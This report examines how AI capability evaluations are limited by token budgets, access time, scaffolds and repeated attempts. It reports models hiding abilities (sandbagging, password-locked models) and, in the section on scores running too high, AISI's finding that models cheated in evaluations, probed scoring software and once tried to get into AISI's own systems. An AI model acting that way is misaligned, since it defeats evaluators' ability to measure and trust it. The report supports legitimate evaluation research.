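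METR says it uses the tokens it receives for "evaluations, research, and engineering", so they support work beyond any one test. Without free tokens, METR would have to pay for that work or do less of it. A developer that disliked a report could provide fewer tokens next time without giving a reason. Nothing in the public record suggests that this has happened to METR. It also has some protection because it gets tokens from several companies, and no single one could cut off its whole supply.

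In its survey answers, OpenAI says that CAISI, AISI and METR have no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependency on it. It says only that Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio have no governance ties to it, which suggests that it pays them or buys other services from them. Companies in other industries normally pay their auditors too. Illinois's SB 315, which provides for yearly outside audits of large AI developers from 2028, allows the developer to pay the auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the outcome. It rules out an audit if either party has a financial interest in the other.

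Outside funding would solve only part of the problem. If a government or foundation paid METR's full token bill, METR would no longer owe developers anything for its research. But it would still need a developer's permission to query an unreleased model, and the developer would still set the number of tokens per minute. A low quota can restrict a test as much as a short access window, and outsiders are less likely to notice it because system cards rarely report rate limits, though they sometimes give the dates of access.

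Once a model is public, testers can buy their own tokens, up to the limits that apply to any customer. OpenAI says they can publish the results of such independent tests without its approval. METR occasionally tests models this way, without the developer's involvement, as it did with several from DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025.

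## Do developers put more engineering effort into their tests than outsiders can?

Getting the most out of a model takes more than tokens, because somebody has to work out why it failed and what would help. Developers are better placed to do that than outside testers. They have months with successive versions of the model, their own training systems, and staff who use the model every day. It is less clear that they use these advantages when they test for dangerous capabilities. In one of the few published cases where a developer and an outsider ran the same tasks on the same model, the outsider's score was more than twice the developer's.

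### What elicitation work involves

In METR's example guidelines (2024), a team improves the agent on a practice set of tasks and then scores it on a separate test set. METR called its recommendations reasoned guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

Much of the work is reading failed runs and deciding what went wrong. Under METR's guidelines, a failure is spurious if it has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the agent's software may cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may submit its answer without checking it, even though most of its tokens are unused. The tester should correct these failures even in the test set, since a determined user would. A failure is "real" if it has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. The tester should try to fix these failures on the practice tasks but count any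 that remain in the test set. Some fixes help on one task and hurt on another. For example, an agent that checks every step carefully may run out of tokens before it finishes.

The tester keeps going until no spurious failures remain and the tester has seriously tried to fix the main types of real failure. If new types keep appearing, METR lets the tester stop after dealing with the five most important.

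AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* gives an idea of how much reading this takes. It covers 6,390 transcripts, or ten attempts by each of nine models at each of 71 hacking exercises. Many were as long as a novel. One model refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered the provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Several often gave up on difficult tasks. AISI had told the models to call a tool at every turn, but two did so less than half the time.

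Spending ten minutes on each transcript would take one person more than 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Testers therefore need software to do most of the reading, but METR still asks in its guidelines for a written explanation of every imperfect run in the test set.

The next step is to correct the prompts and tools. If an agent submits its work too early, the tester can show it how many tokens it has left and remind it to check its answer. Testers can do this with ordinary access, although the developer's documentation can save them days of guessing.

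Building a scaffold that suits the model takes longer. The tester may add a better browser, a way to condense the history of a long task, or several copies of the model that criticise each other's work. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

A model can do worse in the setting that looks strongest. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on hacking tests in Deep Think mode, which gives it more computing to reason with, than in its normal mode. METR's guidelines recommend running several versions of the model and scaffold and reporting the best result.

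A tester can also let the model try many times and keep its best attempt. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 16 times on each professional-level hacking challenge and reported "pass@12", the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If a model solved a challenge in 2 of the 16 runs, its average success rate would be 12.5%, but its pass@12 would be 95%, because only 91 of the 1,820 ways to pick 12 of the 16 runs leave out both successes. Repeated attempts take little engineering but multiply the number of queries, so an outsider needs a large query quota.

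Fine-tuning is the step for which outside testers depend most on the developer. They can't fine-tune an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access to its training system or does the training itself. Fine-tuning may well be the step that matters most when a model hides what it can do. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide abilities unless given a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. Fine-tuning worked best, and prompting with examples worked moderately well.

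Developers have reasons to be careful with this kind of access. Charnock and colleagues point out that a tester who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters learns things that would help an attacker if they leaked. Guarding against leaks also takes staff time, which developers may not have to spare. A helpful-only version of the model can partly substitute for fine-tuning, since the developer has already removed the refusals.

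### What internal teams have

An internal team can follow a model through training. Anthropic used 1,000 transcripts to check its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging and refusals. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot, according to a passage the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*. Apollo, an outside tester, received its first checkpoint of the model 12 days before release.

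Developers also learn from their employees' use of a model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after the model was in broad use inside the company. By then OpenAI's staff had tried it on real work, a form of elicitation that no outsider can match in a few days. Meta said its outside tests of Muse Spark came before broad internal use.

For some questions, developers now rely on this experience more than on tests. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.7 could not automate the company's research. It based this partly on the trend in its models' general capabilities and on the judgement of the officer responsible for its safety policy, who drew on day-to-day use of the model and conversations with employees. Anthropic also ran task-based tests but didn't base the conclusion on them.

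Internal teams can turn their own work into tests. One of OpenAI's tests uses 41 real bugs from its research experiments, and another uses 20 problems that each delayed senior staff for at least a day. These tests are probably closer to the work of an AI company than anything an outsider could write. But outsiders can't easily rerun them or judge whether they are hard enough.

METR has sometimes left a risk out of its assessments because it lacked this kind of inside knowledge. It did not assess whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max might sabotage OpenAI's work in general, partly because it thought a convincing answer might require "much deeper engagement and collaboration with the developer".

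The difference in scaffolds may be smaller than METR expected. In 2024 it assumed that developers would have significantly better agents than its own, with improved browsing, use of images and handling of long tasks. Yet Google used METR's "Modular" scaffold, with minimal changes, to test its Gemini models on AI research, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did much worse in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in METR's. Developers may have better private scaffolds that they don't use for these tests, or their advantage may be smaller than outsiders assume.

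### How many people do the work?

Developers disclose little about how many people work on safety. The Future of Life Institute asked them for the number of technical staff on each safety research team, and only Z.ai gave a figure (more than ten). OpenAI listed eight teams and projects without saying how many people worked on any of them. Even a full headcount would be a poor measure of the effort behind a particular test, because safety researchers also do many other kinds of work.

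AISI, a government body, described its evaluation team in 2024 as one of the largest in the world. It can therefore assign several specialist groups to a model at once, which a small nonprofit cannot do.

In its *Autonomy evals guide*, METR hoped that a small, experienced team that was already set up could do this level of elicitation within a month, or about 21 working days. METR had 10 working days with each of the two Anthropic models it tested in September 2026, so it would need about twice as many people to do a month's work in that time. Even that might not be enough, because engineers can't fix the failures in a run until it has finished and somebody has read it.

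### What developers report about their own elicitation

In mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute reviewed how nine developers explained the elicitation behind their dangerous-capability tests. The table gives examples for five of them. The institute found no mention of elicitation for the other four: DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral.

| Developer and model | Repeated attempts or extra reasoning | Tools and scaffold | Version with refusals removed or reduced |
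|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 trials per challenge in one set of hacking tests; extended thinking in most weapons tests | biology software, search tools, custom hacking harness | weapons and AI research |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | pass@12 on hacking challenges | Linux machines with hacking tools, browsers, specialised chips | supplied to outside testers for biology and hacking |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Deep Think mode in every area | custom hacking agent, METR's scaffold for AI research | none listed |
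| Meta, Muse Spark | up to 30 attempts at hacking challenges | simple agent with full use of a Linux machine, biology software | weapons and social engineering |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | none listed | none listed | several areas |

None of the entries mentions fine-tuning a model to be better at a dangerous task, although the EU's code of practice lists fine-tuning as an example of good elicitation. Developers may have done it without reporting it.

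Meta's entry is a clear improvement on the 2025 edition, in which the Future of Life Institute found no mention of elicitation for Llama 4. But the table can't show how much work each developer did. An entry listing tools, repeated attempts and a helpful-only version would look the same whether one engineer had spent two days on them or ten engineers had spent two months.

Developers also limited what the model could do in some of the listed tests. Anthropic ran hacking tests of Opus 4.7 with extended thinking off and other settings at their defaults, though it gave the model a separate tool for reasoning between steps. Meta ran some sensitive biology tests on isolated machines with no outside tools and described the results as a lower bound.

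Developers promise more than this in their written policies. One policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), says that elicitation should reflect the resources available to the attackers the developer is worried about, and mentions fine-tuning and groups of cooperating agents. The review scored this explanation 75% and noted that it lacks specifics, such as how much computing goes into fine-tuning.

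Reports on individual tests give even less detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' accounts of their biology and chemistry tests against a list of reporting criteria. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. For each model's best-reported test, the Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report met 5 of 19. Outside reports also have gaps. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out important context, such as how much access the testers had.

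### When both sides run the same test

Few published results allow a direct comparison. The clearest is on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that METR created, where a score of 1 very roughly matches a human expert. On part of it, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model, which is a difference from Anthropic's score ten times as large as the one Anthropic measured between the two models.

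Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, highlighted these figures in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*. He suspected that Anthropic's elicitation was worse than METR's. Anthropic had written that "internal infrastructural differences" made its scores not directly comparable with METR's, and that it aimed to reduce those differences. Stein-Perlman said that he hadn't investigated the cause and that METR reported its results in a complicated way. METR had also written the test, so it knew it better than anyone. The comparison shows that an outsider can get a far higher score than a developer, but not how much of the difference came from engineering.

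In another case, a researcher, Borislav Mavrin, nearly matched the developer's result. He scored 60.4% with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, compared with OpenAI's published 60.7%. According to the website Nexairi Mentis, he first had to work out that the model calls tools from its training even when the prompt doesn't mention them. OpenAI had not documented this. Because gpt-oss-20b is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, Mavrin could take as long as he needed. A tester with only a week might have run out of time and reported a lower score.

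Other comparisons use different tests. Anthropic and AISI both found Claude Opus 5 somewhat weaker at hacking than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that, on two tests of exploiting software flaws, Opus 5 did well at first with a two-hour limit but fell behind with a six-hour one. Two careful teams could therefore have disagreed about the difference between these models just because they chose different time limits.

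### Criticism of developers' tests, and their replies

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Stein-Perlman argued that developers' reports understate their models' capabilities substantially, and sometimes massively. Besides RE-Bench, he cited a hacking test on which Meta had reported very low scores. When other researchers let the model reason step by step and use tools, its score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. In its next report, Meta listed the lack of both as a limitation but kept the same method. Stein-Perlman acknowledges that the model was not dangerous, but Meta's test could not have shown that.

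He also criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for giving models only one attempt at AI research tasks. Google DeepMind had also allowed only one attempt on its only test of this kind, and reported a score of about 0.15. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72.

Whether allowing only one attempt is too strict depends on the task. In the *gpt-oss model card*, OpenAI defends the limit for software tests because a real engineer has to make a change without seeing the tests that will be used to judge it. Having ten answers helps much less if nobody can tell which one is right. This is a good argument for some software work, but a much weaker one for hacking, where an attacker usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked, and for research tasks where a quick measurement shows which version is best.

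Stein-Perlman called his examples cherry-picked and said that public information didn't allow a systematic study. Some undisclosed testing practices were also better than he feared. He found no mention of repeated attempts in the hacking tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, though he had heard that Google allowed at least ten, and the Future of Life Institute later listed 10 to 50. His examples date from 2025 or earlier, and some practices have clearly improved since, notably at Meta. But the examples still show that a developer's larger resources don't guarantee a better test.

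Internal teams are often short of time too. The staff who spoke to the Financial Times in 2025 said that both they and outside testers had only days for some tests. The lack of time seems to affect slow studies most. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic ran no human uplift trial for Opus 4.7, after running two for Opus 4.6. It also found no mention of a controlled trial by OpenAI since the GPT-5 system card. The companies may have judged that another trial would add little, but outsiders with a week of access aren't running these trials either.

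### What outsiders add to developers' own tests

Much of developers' own testing draws on outside work. OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-5.5 include 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio and a set of questions from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Google uses METR's RE-Bench and developed one of its hacking tests with an outside partner. Anthropic brought in nine biology experts and two chemistry experts to probe Opus 4.7. They found it good at combining published knowledge but overconfident about whether a synthesis would work.

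Outsiders can also find mistakes by repeating a developer's tests. The Frontier Model Forum says this often reveals errors in the original work, or scores that change with small variations in the prompt. But testers need the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical model, and developers may be unable to share some of these without revealing company secrets.

Outsiders need less access to review the developer's method, and OpenAI arranged such a review before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Anyone would be able to download and retrain this model, so OpenAI fine-tuned it for biology and hacking to learn how dangerous an attacker could make it. It used what it called its "field-leading" training system. The outside reviewers read a draft of the method, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial on o4-mini, and then met OpenAI's researchers.

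METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) made 17 recommendations, seven of them on elicitation. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, including five of those seven. METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions. It was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten human experts, so a higher score could have changed the verdict. At METR's suggestion, OpenAI trained the model on material more like that test, using laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. OpenAI also reran its models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA because the earlier version had overstated their performance.

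OpenAI turned down reviewers' advice to let the model make several attempts in every test and pick the best. It replied that it had partly tried this and expected little extra gain from running everything again. That prediction may have been right, but OpenAI didn't rerun all the tests to check it. It also adopted only two of METR's six suggestions for further tests.

OpenAI told reviewers to suggest only changes that it could make within 14 business days. METR could therefore suggest improvements to OpenAI's existing tests, but not a new test that would take longer to build. OpenAI also limited the question to attackers with modest resources. METR notes that a biology start-up that did major retraining and published the result would have been out of scope.

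Within those limits, the review combined the developer's training system and staff with an outsider's judgement about what was missing. METR prompted changes that it could hardly have made itself in a short access window. Such reviews are rare. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute looked at nine developers and found no mention of an independent review of any company's own safety tests for its flagship model.

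## How much capability can a short or cheap test miss?

A test that stops a model after a million tokens can miss much of the model's capability or almost none, depending on the subject. The most careful measurements come from AISI, where McFadyen and colleagues tested three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT (5, 5.2 and 5.4). All six used the same simple scaffold. When a run's history grew too long, the model summarised it and carried on. The model could also submit an answer, think again and submit another, up to 999 times, and the researchers counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right.

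They recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best answer. This let them work out what a model would have scored with a lower token limit, without running the test again. The table compares the full limit with the highest limit in common use. The last column gives the gain from a model's first answer to its best one. The two gains overlap, so they can't be added together.

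| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Gain from the higher limit | Gain from answering again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
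| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

These averages don't show the big differences between models. The reported FrontierMath gain is 11.7 points, plus or minus 11.0, based on only 12 problems.

AISI's July 2026 briefing *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks when the limit rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This can be consistent with the software figures because 1 million is near the bottom of the usual range. Testers who stop there miss a lot of capability, but they would miss little by stopping at 7 or 16 million.

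In medicine, a higher token limit barely improved the results of a single long run. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total number of tokens among ten separate attempts, the chance of at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%, though this only helps a user who can tell which of the ten answers is best.

The true loss from a low token limit could be smaller than the table suggests. The researchers' calculation treats a million-token run as a longer run cut off partway, but a model told that it has only a million tokens might work faster and finish. On the other hand, a scaffold built for each benchmark might have got more out of the extra tokens, and the researchers call their results a conservative lower bound.

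### Hacking tests lose more

On AISI's 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI and Irregular had found the same in a joint study in March 2026. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the token limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which works out to about 5.4 points per doubling.

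Tests with low token limits miss the most capability on long tasks, which are often the ones that matter most for safety. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

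AISI also estimated how the token limit affects a stricter version of the time horizon, the length of hacking task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the set takes 12 hours and only six take eight or more. AISI had also said there that without the lower limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon at all. The true increase may be more or less than sevenfold, but it is clearly large.

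Tests with small budgets miss more capability as models improve. Until late 2025, extra budget rarely changed the results of hacking tests, because models lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from a mistake. Newer models keep making progress when given more budget. For models from the past year, AISI's fitted trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A tester who keeps the same limit from year to year will therefore underestimate how fast models are improving.

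Testers who are short of time can't easily compensate by running many short attempts in parallel. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models benefit less from separate attempts than older models do. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long attempt that used the same number of tokens.

A bigger budget doesn't always improve results on security tasks, though. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with BOTS v1, a test of defensive work. Success rose with spending on Cybench, but extra budget made no meaningful difference on BOTS v1, where Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while spending less than some of the other models.

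### A newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview around the time Anthropic announced it in April 2026. The model completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 of its 32 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It did not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment.

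Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. It was the first model to complete both. Anthropic also gave the newer checkpoint to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI's first published results were therefore for a weaker model than the one those partners were using.

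AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in these tests, so a bigger budget doesn't explain the improvement. Some of it could be luck. Two equally good checkpoints would show a gap at least as large as 3 versus 6 on The Last Ones 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. The success on Cooling Tower makes luck a less likely explanation, and AISI considers the newer checkpoint stronger.

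Another month with the first checkpoint would not have shown AISI what the second could do. AISI needed the later version or a second round of testing to see that. The first test was also limited by its token budget, since the model was still making progress when it reached 100 million tokens. The difference between 3 and 6 successes reflects only the change in the model and luck, and it is unknown how far the first checkpoint could have got with more tokens.

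### What ten attempts can show

If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts at a task, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%. If it succeeds in 6 of 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%. Ten attempts at a long task are a lot by current standards, but they still leave the success rate very uncertain.

Failures are even harder to interpret, since even a model that succeeds 5% of the time will probably fail ten times in a row. A tester who has seen only failures can ask how high the true rate might still be. If the rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

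p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

A model that fails ten attempts in a row could still have a true success rate of one in four. For larger numbers of attempts, the highest success rate compatible with n failures and no successes, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by n.

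An attacker would care about the cost per success, a measure that Irregular has proposed for hacking tests. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. If a model succeeds in 5% of such runs, an attacker would need 20 runs per success on average, at a cost of about $200. A tester who makes five attempts has a 77% chance of seeing no successes and would then report a score of zero.

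Raising the token limit can reduce the chance of missing a capability more than adding attempts does. If 50 million tokens raised the success rate from 5% to 30%, as in AISI's illustration, the chance of ten failures in a row would fall from 60% to 3%.

Extra attempts also help weaker models. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that a model with 32 billion parameters, small by frontier standards, scored significantly higher on hacking tests when allowed more attempts and more steps, though with diminishing returns. NIST similarly suggests that tests of attacks that hijack an AI agent may give more realistic results if each attack is tried multiple times.

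These formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. That is reasonable for repeated attempts at one task, but the chance varies greatly between tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task is informative only for the mixed group, so for the other two the tester would learn more from new tasks.

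An overall score across many tasks is also much more reliable than the result on any one of them. AISI's 71 exercises, with five attempts each, give 355 attempts. For a model that succeeds about half the time, the margin of error is between 5 and 12 percentage points, depending on how similar the results of repeated attempts at the same task are. That is precise enough to compare most models, but it doesn't show whether a model can carry out one particular dangerous task.

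### How much a better scaffold adds

According to AISI, research on older models suggested that elicitation techniques could improve performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times the compute. Newer studies show results ranging from very large gains to drops in performance.

One of the largest gains comes from *Self-Harness* (2026), in which models improved their own scaffolds. (This and several related papers use "harness" to mean a scaffold.) Z.ai's GLM-5 went from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, a set of tasks that use everyday apps. The model, its tools and its budget stayed the same. Scores also rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark on tasks the models had not used to improve their scaffolds.

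The gain from improving a scaffold depends heavily on how good it already was. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), models tried to improve several starting scaffolds for GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. They gained 0.31 on average, on a normalised scale, when they started from an empty shell that scored zero, but only 0.02 when they started from a working scaffold that scored 0.60. The pattern was the same on Terminal-Bench. A tester who already has a decent scaffold may therefore lose little by not improving it further.

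People can still find improvements that models miss. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) studied ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. Claude Opus 5 averaged about 40 on 20 of the games with scaffolds it built itself, but reached 100 on every public game with a scaffold that people helped design. The better scaffold kept a complete record of each game for the model to consult and called the model many more times. GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, scored 99.9 on the official leaderboard with a simple scaffold.

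*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared five models in three scaffolds, and the results did not support Starace's advance prediction that scaffolds would matter less as models improve. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 6 for GPT-5.5. The 28-point gap leaves out runs that failed because of a software bug, and it halves to 14 points if those runs count as wrong answers. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. Starace cites an earlier study with an even larger effect, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort.

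Some of these gains are not improvements in what the model can do. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found that in many settings, much of the gain came from fitting the scaffold to the benchmark or from using more computing on each task. In one framework, extra computing accounted for 75% of the gain. For some small models, the improved scaffold was a set of fixed rules that solved the tasks without calling the model.

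A safety tester should treat these two causes differently. A gain from a scaffold with the benchmark's answers built in is not evidence that the model is dangerous. But an attacker can also use extra computing, so any gain from it is part of the risk.

More work on a scaffold can also lower a model's score. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna's average score fell by 9.23 points when it modified its own scaffold. Its changes deleted parts of the history that it still needed, which led to long runs. It misread these as useless repetition and cut the history further. Human engineers in a hurry could make the same mistake, especially if they have no time to compare the new scaffold with the old one.

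A small team or budget can sometimes be enough to get good results. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, opened two hacking competitions to AI teams and offered $7,500 in prizes. The AI teams finished in the top 5% of one competition, which had 400 teams, and the top 10% of the other, which had 8,000. Petrov and Volkov argue that some earlier evaluations had dramatically underestimated what AI could do. Testers can hardly hold a public competition with an unreleased model, so this approach mostly shows what users may achieve after release.

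None of these scaffold studies retrained a frontier model, so they leave open how much fine-tuning would add.

### Tests repeated after release

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outsiders using better scaffolds have reportedly found greater hacking ability in some models than testing before release had measured. METR had expected more work to raise the scores of o1-preview and o3, too.

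But METR's own later checks of two other models found little that it had missed. In February 2026, it tested GPT-5 again using OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and Claude Opus 4.5 using Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI and Anthropic had put far more work into these scaffolds than METR had put into its own. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither scaffold made a statistically significant difference. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of resamples of the data, and Codex did in 14.5%. METR also raised the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the preliminary result barely changed.

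METR cautions that it had adapted the two scaffolds only roughly, and that a version of GPT-5 trained specially for Codex might have done better. It also notes that companies design these tools for people who check the work as it proceeds, while METR's tasks leave the model on its own. Still, six months of progress in scaffolds after GPT-5's release did not make the model perform much better on these tasks.

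A result can change after release for reasons unrelated to elicitation. In January 2026, METR re-estimated some released models after expanding its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubling the number that take eight hours or longer. The estimates changed mainly because of the new tasks and random noise, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, which changed the published numbers without any new runs (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

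No published experiment seems to have varied calendar time alone, for example by giving two similar teams the same model for one week and for one month. Charnock and colleagues argue for longer testing windows by reasoning about what testers could do with the time. This is plausible, but extra time only helps if testers can use it for more tokens, more attempts, better scaffolds or harder tasks. A one-week test with 50 million tokens per attempt and a good scaffold could easily find more than a one-month test with 1 million. A short testing window is therefore not enough reason to assume that a model is more capable than its score suggests.

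### Short tests can also score too high

Every model that AISI has checked for cheating tried it at least some of the time. In hacking tests, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were off limits, or probed the testing software for the answer. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes one case in which AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

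AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a result, and it believes that no successful cheating has inflated its published scores. No quick check can replace this work, because models often didn't admit to cheating when asked, and many didn't mention it in their reasoning. They also described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI warns that pressure to move quickly may leave outside testers too little time for such checks. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a result can depend on them.

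Choosing the best of several results also inflates a score. Suppose a tester tries three scaffolds on 40 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with each. If all the outcomes are independent, the best of the three scores will average about 57% by luck alone. Running the winning scaffold again on fresh tasks removes the error, but a team with three days may not have time for another round of testing.

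### When would a missed gain change a release decision?

A missed gain matters most when a model is close to a threshold. A developer might add protections once a model can reliably do hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours. By AISI's estimates, the best models would fall well short of that threshold with 2.5 million tokens but go well past it with 50 million. Both tests would lead to the same decision if the threshold were one hour (add the protections) or 40 hours (don't add them). Meta's hacking test missed an enormous gain on one set of tasks, as *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes, but the model was still not dangerous.

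It also matters whether a real attacker could get the same gain. AISI's most expensive hacking runs cost less than $60, which almost anyone could afford. Some gains depend on knowing whether an answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the higher token limit added 15.5 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when they didn't. A hacker gets this feedback from the attack itself, which either works or fails. Someone following a model's instructions for making a pathogen may not find out for weeks whether they worked, so a tester who supplied instant feedback on that task would measure an advantage the attacker doesn't have.

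Experts disagree, though less than it first appears, about whether any test can rule out danger. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish the minimum a model can do but can't set an upper limit. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that sets such a limit, but only for particular models in a particular setting. The second claim is narrower, and it is much easier to show that a criminal with $1,000 and a month can't get a dangerous result from a model than to show that nobody ever will.

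The developer also has to allow for improvements after the test. Its safety policy usually calls for a new assessment after further training, but *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) points out that better scaffolds can make a model more capable without triggering one. Similarly, if the price of tokens halves, an attacker can buy twice as many for the same money. In AISI's illustration, that alone would add about five points to the success rate.

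## How do testers fit a useful evaluation into a short window?

Testers do as much of the work as they can before the window opens. They write tasks, measure how long people take to complete them, build the software that scores the answers, and try everything out on public models. If nothing breaks, they only have to swap in the new model. This is probably how AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6 for sabotage in three working days.

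### What has to exist before access begins

The slowest step is timing how long people take to complete the tasks. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them, and a 40-hour task takes each person a full working week, half the time METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. According to a comment on the online forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, timing people on two of METR's main task collections took several researcher-years, and the set of human times is still incomplete.

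Many of the human times are therefore estimates. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for errors in the human times. If all the times were wrong in the same direction, by about as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 10 hours could then mean a true horizon anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. METR's estimate of how fast horizons grow changed by less than 10% in every variation. The suite is therefore better for tracking progress between models than for deciding whether one model is just above or just below a threshold.

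Trial runs on public models give testers scores to compare with the new model's, and they also expose faulty tasks. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, which together made up almost a third of the suite. These tasks generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that made cheating easy. A tester who found that many faulty tasks during a two-week window would have little time to fix and rerun them.

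### One test in Inspect, from task to score

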